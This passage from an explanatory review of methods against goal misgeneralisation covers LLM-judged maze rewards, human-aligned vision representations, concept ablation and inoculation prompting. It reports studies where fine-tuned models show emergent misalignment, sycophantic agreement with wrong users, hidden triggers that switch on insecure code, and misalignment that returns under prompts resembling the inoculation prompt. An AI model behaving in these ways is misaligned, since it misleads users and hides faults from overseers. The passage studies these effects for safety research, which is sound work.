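where *R*(ω) is the total reward along a route. If one route's total is 2 higher, the formula predicts that GPT-4 will prefer it 88% of the time. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this learned reward.

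The method improved performance in new mazes for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner. The learned reward may have favoured the cheese, but it could not correct the agent because the agent was back in mazes where going to the corner also meant reaching the cheese. Better judgements help only when the two goals lead to different behaviour.

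GPT-4 was not a very good judge of whether a route reached the cheese. It was right in 77% of examples, where guessing would give 50%, and it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Newer models would probably do better. But the researchers supplied the intended respect by telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the goal was to reach the cheese. They also decided which warning to act on. The sample answer they print lists eight possible problems, including larger mazes and fake cheeses, but they followed up only the cheese's location, which Langosco and colleagues had already shown to matter.

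### New representations

The methods described so far correct one task at a time. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead changed what vision networks treat as similar before the networks learned a new task.

The researchers first used a linear map to fit a network to people's odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" then sorted a large collection of photographs into clusters and judged new sets of three, giving each picture a probability of being the odd one out. The researchers fine-tuned other networks to match those probabilities. This method let them generate as many training examples as they wanted from a limited number of human choices.

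The retraining changed how the networks grouped things. In one network, pictures of lizards had been close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizard pictures were closer to those of other animals. On questions about broad categories, the networks matched people's majority answer 36% to 57% of the time before retraining and 66% to 69% afterwards.

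To test generalisation, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the networks' activations. When the classifiers had only one labelled picture per class, retraining the networks improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also improved accuracy in every test where the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of each class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

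Retraining makes the model treat pictures as less similar when people would class them differently. This probably helps in the same way that rescaling changed what a new output learned from the yellow line.

Here the intended similarity comes from the people who made the original choices, although nobody told them which kind of similarity to use. This approach suits object classification, because the classes are usually categories that people already recognise. It is much less promising for an agent's goal. If people grouped CoinRun pictures by their end walls, retraining on their answers would reinforce the wrong goal.

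### New limits on learning

The penalties that kept bad advice within medicine, or goblins within one persona, limit how much training can change a model's behaviour in other contexts. Designers can also try to block an unwanted feature directly. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed doing this by removing a concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning, which they call targeted concept ablation. If *v* is the concept's direction, with length 1, then removing it from an activation vector *h* gives

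$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Later layers can't learn to use a concept whose direction is missing. In the example with the yellow line, a new output trained on the line's original activations, (2, 1), responded more to the yellow gem than to the red line. Removing the yellow direction changes the training example to (0, 1), so the output learns the weights (0, 1). It then gives 0 for the gem and 1 for the red line, even if someone restores the yellow direction afterwards.

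*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests a related method on ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore depended on somebody deciding which concepts were artefacts. Blocking one direction may also not be enough to prevent a behaviour, since Turner and Soligo found two nearly perpendicular directions that both caused misalignment.

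Inoculation prompting is simpler because it changes only the instructions in the training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed this instruction for testing. That model answered in English but still often used capitals.

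Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This resembles deliberate gradient starvation. With the usual loss, the push towards a word is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

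Two of their results support this explanation. A prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of the unwanted behaviour, did not work. They also taught a model to associate one name with capitals and another with Spanish, and found that prompts relying on either association worked only after the model had learned it.

A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) includes two tests that closely resemble goal misgeneralisation, because the training answers were correct. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. All the training reviews that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 2 or less. The test reviews had the opposite pattern. Training prompts that told the model to expect higher scores for ambience made it much more accurate on the test, and the best one recovered most of the accuracy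 lost because of the misleading pattern. Prompts about food or shoe size were much less effective.

In the other test, users proposed correct answers to maths problems during training, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this habit, but the wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, the correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt elicited the behaviour before training, so this method could not help choose among them.

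### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned answers returned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Harmless prompts in a similar form could have this effect, as could prompts with the opposite meaning. Training on answers that came from the model itself or included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

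Adding harmless training data had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. When the questions were edited to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time in the three cases they highlight. They still consider these methods potentially useful, since the methods often remove misalignment in ordinary contexts and can reduce it in the others.

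*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an attempt to confine bad behaviour to prompts containing an invented word. The behaviour could still appear without the word, and it often did when the word was replaced with English synonyms or the prompt was negated. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt.

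Inoculation therefore also depends on which new prompts the model treats as similar to the inoculation prompt. The designer wants the model to compare prompts by meaning, but it seems to compare them partly by form.

### Confusions that nobody has named

A common objection to all these methods is that they work only against confusions the designer has already identified. A designer who suspects that an agent is following the coin's position can move the coin, but the dangerous confusions may be ones nobody has thought of.

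The objection applies fully to moving the coin by hand, blocking a concept that someone has labelled an artefact, and inoculating against a particular pattern, such as the one with ambience. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning.

With more general inoculation prompts, the designer needs to know less about the problem in advance. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three different datasets, including the harmless-looking set of unpopular tastes, and it greatly reduced emergent misalignment in each. They also trained a model on data where a hidden trigger in the prompt switched on insecure code. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying it largely stopped the trigger from causing misaligned answers. But prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less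 effective, so the designer still had to know what kind of problem to expect.

Retraining on human judgements also doesn't require anyone to name a confusion, but it can correct only confusions that conflict with how people group things. Feedback from a language model might reveal a confusion the designer had missed. The maze experiment doesn't show that it can, because its designers already knew about the confusion.

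Minimax regret and multiple reward hypotheses come closest to answering the objection, since neither needs a description of the wrong goal. Both still need cases where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. The minimax theorem covers only levels that the adversary can produce, and a person choosing between pictures can't use a difference they can't see, such as one that depends on a single colour channel. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because designers have to provide cases that would reveal the confusion, even if they can't name it and don't know which cases those are.

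A blind experiment could test how much this matters. One team would pick confusions at random from a long list, including some that people can't easily see, and build training levels around them. A second team would receive the levels, the reward and a level generator with many adjustable properties, but would not be told the confusion. It would train agents with a method such as minimax regret, and the first team would test them on levels where the intended and unintended goals required different behaviour. For comparison, the first team would also test agents given ordinary training and agents trained by a team that knew the confusion. If the blind team's agents did nearly as well as the informed team's across most of the list, the objection would fail for that method, at least for confusions that the generator could reveal.

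For language models, much of the test material already exists in the fine-tuning sets that Ye and colleagues' search produced. Researchers could choose one general inoculation prompt in advance, apply it to all of these sets, and count how often it removed the side effect while the model still learned what the examples openly taught. They would also have to test each model with prompts resembling the inoculation prompt, because if the side effect returned, the training would only have hidden it.
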